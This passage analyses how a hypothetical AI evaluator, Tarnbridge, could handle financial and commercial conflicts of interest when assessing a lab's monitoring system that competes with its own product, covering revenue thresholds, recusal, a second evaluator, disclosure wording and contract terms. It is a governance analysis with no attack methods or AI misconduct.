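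The investor's interest is easier to predict. Suppose its 15% stake in Tarnbridge is worth $12 million and its 0.1% stake in Lab B is worth $300 million. If a bad report on Lab A raised Lab B's value by 1%, the investor would gain $3 million, a quarter of the value of its Tarnbridge stake. Someone assessing Tarnbridge should ask whether this investor has a seat on the board and whether the board sees draft reports.

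The next step is to work out how much Tarnbridge depends on each lab.

| Lab | Paid last year | Share of all revenue ($10.0m) | Share without grants ($7.5m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.8m | 18% | 24% |
| B | $1.0m | 10% | 13% |
| C | $0.8m | 8% | 11% |

Under the 10% limit for credit rating agencies, Tarnbridge could not assess Lab A or Lab B, but it could assess Lab C. Lab B is exactly at the limit, and one more dollar from any other customer would put it under. If grants don't count as revenue, all three labs are over the limit. There is a good case for leaving out grants that pay for particular projects, because Tarnbridge couldn't use them to replace a lost customer.

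The new job would increase Tarnbridge's dependence on Lab A. If nothing else changed, Lab A would supply $2.2 million of Tarnbridge's $10.4 million revenue this year, or 21%. A rule based on last year's revenue wouldn't reflect this increase until the assessment was over.

The competing tool also means Tarnbridge could not be a type A inspection body for this job, though it could be type non-A if it used separate staff.

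The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is harder to apply, because it doesn't define the "significant commercial business" it rules out. Lab A's $0.6 million for the tool is only 6% of Tarnbridge's revenue and half of what Lab A pays in fees. But software is usually more profitable than research. If Tarnbridge's profit margin is 80% on the tool and 10% on evaluations, it makes $480,000 in profit from Lab A's tool contract and $120,000 from its evaluations. Tarnbridge's owners would probably be more upset to lose the tool contract than the evaluations, so it seems reasonable to call the tool contract significant.

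Labs may use a looser definition. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, the same day the open letter appeared. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the arrangement over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. It conceded that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither exists yet. If Accenture meets the letter's condition, Tarnbridge surely does too.

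Anthropic's own test of independence is that an evaluator shouldn't own equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Tarnbridge owns no shares in Lab A. Its financial dependence on Lab A is a matter of degree. If each of its 40 employees costs $250,000 a year, losing Lab A would mean cutting about seven jobs, which would hurt but wouldn't close the company. Tarnbridge would depend on Lab A operationally if its tool ran on Lab A's models and couldn't easily switch to another lab's.

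### What each choice would cost

Tarnbridge has seven main choices, and it can combine several of them.

| Choice | Cost to Tarnbridge | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the conflicts | A few hours' work and perhaps some readers' trust | The conflict is small and outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Recuse staff | About $40,000 for replacements | The conflict belongs to a person, such as someone with a job offer from Lab A |
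| Separate the product team | About $200,000 a year | The product doesn't compete with what Tarnbridge is assessing |
| Bring in a second evaluator | About $96,000 | The second evaluator has no rival product and is free to disagree in public |
| Stop selling the tool to assessed labs | $600,000 a year in revenue | The lab's purchases are the only serious conflict |
| Decline the job | The $400,000 fee | Another competent evaluator could do it |
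| Spin off the product | $4.5 million a year in revenue, plus legal costs | Most future jobs would involve rival products, and the two companies have different owners |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but Tarnbridge may need Lab A's permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and one excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential. An evaluator that signed the same clause could not reveal its fee without OpenAI's consent. Tarnbridge should therefore agree with Lab A on the wording of its disclosure before it signs anything. Even full disclosure isn't enough for this job, because few readers could check the main conclusion, which is a judgement about whether the monitor is good enough.

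Recusal would keep out the two engineers who designed Tarnbridge's tool. It should also cover any director appointed by the investor that owns shares in Lab B. Transluce's conflict policy is a useful model for this because its "personnel" include board members and some contractors as well as employees. But recusal can't remove a company-wide conflict, and everyone at Tarnbridge works for a business that gets 45% of its revenue from the tool.

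Separating the product team would mean paying for another manager, separate file storage and a yearly check by an outsider. Separation would protect Lab A as well as the public, because evaluators will learn how Lab A's monitor works and a competitor could use that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods and limits on what evaluators can take off site. Tarnbridge could agree that nobody who works on the assessment will join its product team for a year. Both teams would still have the same shareholders, who gain if Lab A's monitor looks weak.

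A second evaluator would address that problem most directly. Suppose it sends two researchers for six weeks at $8,000 per person per week, for a total of $96,000. Six weeks should be enough to do useful work. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second evaluator could repeat a sample of Tarnbridge's tests and write the overall conclusion, while Tarnbridge contributes its knowledge of how monitors fail.

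Suitable candidates exist. In the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI wrote that METR had recently stress-tested one of OpenAI's monitors and that the two organizations had preliminarily agreed to another such assessment. The two evaluators would also need permission to disagree in public, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks labs to encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ.

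If Lab A paid the second evaluator, both evaluators would have a reason to please it. If Tarnbridge paid, the second evaluator might want more work from Tarnbridge. A grant from a funder with no stake in either company would be better, and $96,000 is a small amount for a large foundation.

Ending its tool sales to Lab A would cost Tarnbridge a lot of money for little benefit. Lab A's share of revenue would fall to 12.8% (1.2 ÷ 9.4), still above the rating agencies' limit, and Lab B's would rise to 10.6%. Tarnbridge would still compete with Lab A, and would have one less reason to go easy on it. A cheaper alternative is to freeze the contract. Lab A would keep the tool at the current price until a year after the report, and neither side could cancel or expand the deal before then. That would stop Lab A from using the contract as a threat or a reward while Tarnbridge is working, although both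 would know it eventually comes up for renewal.

Spinning off the tool would leave Tarnbridge with $5.5 million of revenue. Lab A would then supply 22% of it, Lab B 18% and Lab C 15%, which would put all three over the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues note that such limits are easier to meet for firms that also do other kinds of work. The spin-off would end the competition with Lab A only if Tarnbridge's owners didn't keep large stakes in the new company. It might suit an evaluator that expected to spend most of its time assessing monitors, but it would be far too drastic for one job.

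The best choice for Tarnbridge is probably to disclose everything, recuse the engineers and the investor's director, freeze the tool contract and have a second evaluator write the conclusion. Paying for all of this itself would cost Tarnbridge about $136,000, or a third of the fee. Tarnbridge should also separate its product team, but that would protect all its assessments, so it needn't charge the whole cost to this job.

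If Lab A refused to give a second evaluator access, Tarnbridge should decline. It should also decline if Lab A wanted to use the report to show that it was complying with a law, because a regulator might see only the conclusion and Tarnbridge's name.

### The case against strict bans

A simpler rule would bar evaluators from assessing any lab that buys from them or competes with them. The main objection is that this would leave too few competent evaluators. Of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, only METR has no product. Demand for evaluators is also growing. Charnock and colleagues point out that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

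Brundage and colleagues take this objection seriously. They think excluding experts with financial ties could leave too few qualified auditors, while including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts. As a compromise, they propose that the lead auditor own no direct equity in the audited company, while others on the team may own some if they disclose it. They also want to restrict the other services an auditor sells. At Tarnbridge, this compromise would let the tool's designers explain how monitors fail, as long as someone else led the assessment.

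An evaluator can raise a lot of money without a product. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and that the work this would fund included evaluating monitoring systems. That sum is seven times Tarnbridge's annual revenue. But few evaluators have METR's reputation with donors, and even with funding, it takes time to train people to attack a monitor. If METR had to evaluate every monitoring system, the public would depend on one organisation's methods and blind spots.

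The shortage of evaluators is a good reason not to ban everyone who sells an agent product from doing evaluations. It is a weaker reason to reject a narrower ban that only stops evaluators from assessing products that compete directly with their own. Under the narrower ban, Tarnbridge would lose this job but could still test Lab A's models for deception or dangerous knowledge. That ban would be reasonable once two or three evaluators without monitoring products could do the work. Until then, an assessment by Tarnbridge and a second evaluator is better than no assessment.

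### A model disclosure

Tarnbridge could put the following statement on the first page of its report:

> Lab A paid us $400,000 for this assessment. Last year it supplied 18% of our revenue, including $600,000 for our monitoring tool, which competes with the system we assessed. Lab B, a competitor of Lab A, supplied 10%. One of our investors owns shares in Lab B and has not seen our drafts or evidence. Nobody who worked on this report sells our tool or earns anything from its sales, and in the last 48 months none of them has worked for a lab, discussed a job with one or owned shares in one. A second evaluator with no monitoring product repeated a sample of our tests and wrote the overall conclusion. We explain Lab A's two redactions on page 3.

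The statement has to be true, so Tarnbridge may need to change it. If one of the researchers left Lab C two years ago, Tarnbridge should disclose that and whether the researcher kept any shares. It should also name the investor and the second evaluator, because readers would want to look them up.

Other details can come later in the report. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, proposes a checklist of the context an evaluation report should provide. It covers the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the work. Readers deciding whether to trust Tarnbridge need to see the conflicts first, because the conflicts affect how closely they should read the rest.

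### Contract terms

Tarnbridge has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should settle these terms then:

1. Publication: Tarnbridge will publish its report within 90 days of finishing its tests. Lab A will see the report 30 days before publication and may point out errors, but Tarnbridge and the second evaluator decide what it concludes.
2. Redaction: Lab A may remove trade secrets, personal or customer data, and details that would help an attacker. It must give a reason each time and may not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The report may describe what kind of material is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Redactions made for security reasons end after 12 months unless Lab A shows that the danger remains.
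3. Payment: Lab A will pay half the fee on signing and half when it receives a complete draft, whatever the draft concludes. The tool contract stays frozen until 12 months after publication.
4. Early termination: If Lab A ends the work early or withdraws access that it agreed to provide, it will pay the full fee. Tarnbridge may publish its findings up to that point, and explain what happened.

The redaction term follows OpenAI's agreement with Apollo. The older excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 were much less favourable to evaluators. They required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and counted the testers' own results as confidential. One excerpt is still worth copying, though. It barred testers from using confidential information for any purpose except the work itself, which would stop Tarnbridge from using what it learned about Lab A's tool to improve its own.

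There is an argument for doing the work for free, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI, but Apollo Research generally asks for fair market value because it thinks evaluators should be fairly paid. A fixed fee seems acceptable for Tarnbridge, since waiving $400,000 would not change the $1.8 million that Lab A paid last year.

The early termination clause depends on a precise list of what Lab A must provide. An annex that named the models, records and dates would make a dispute like Apollo's with OpenAI less likely. Lab A should also have to explain why it refuses any further access, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

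Tarnbridge and Lab A also need a way to settle disagreements. In Transluce's pilot, complaints go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't work, Transluce can go straight to the committee. Tarnbridge needs a similar route to Lab A's board, because the manager who handles a dispute over redactions might also decide whether to keep buying the tool.

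### How safeguards fail

The table lists common ways that safeguards fail even when they seem well designed, with a sign of each failure and who could notice it.

| Failure | Sign | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators profit from product sales | Bonuses depend on the whole company's revenue, or evaluators hold share options | The board or an outside reviewer |
| Product staff read drafts | Their names appear in the document's access log, or the tool soon gains a feature that fixes an unpublished weakness | Lab A or an outside reviewer |
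| Evaluators drop tests without explanation | The original plan includes tests that the report doesn't mention | Any reader, if Tarnbridge published the plan |
| The lab narrows the scope after signing | The conclusion covers more systems than the evaluators tested | Any careful reader |
| Recused staff stay involved | They attend meetings about the assessment or comment on drafts | Colleagues or the second evaluator |
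| The second evaluator only approves the work | It never disagrees and runs no tests of its own | Any reader who compares several reports |
| The disclosure goes out of date | The same percentages appear two years in a row | Any reader |

Share options are the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose an evaluator at Tarnbridge never speaks to the sales team but holds options on 0.5% of the company. If investors value the company at five times its tool revenue, a $1 million rise in tool sales adds about $25,000 to the value of those options. The model disclosure would then be false, because the evaluator earns something from the tool's sales. Tarnbridge could pay its evaluators more in cash instead, though it might lose some of them to labs that offer shares.

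Product staff might read a draft for an innocent reason, such as checking a technical description. Tarnbridge should have an outside expert or Lab A's engineers do these checks instead. Otherwise, if Tarnbridge's tool gained a feature a month later that fixed a weakness described in the draft, Lab A could reasonably suspect that Tarnbridge had used confidential findings, even if Tarnbridge's engineers had thought of the feature themselves.

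Evaluators also drop tests for good reasons. A test may turn out to be broken, or Lab A may fail to supply the records the test needs. Tarnbridge should give its test plan to the second evaluator before work starts and publish it with the report, along with a dated note on every change and who asked for it. If most of the dropped tests were ones that Lab A's monitor was likely to fail or that Tarnbridge's own tool would also have failed, the second evaluator should run them before anyone publishes a conclusion.
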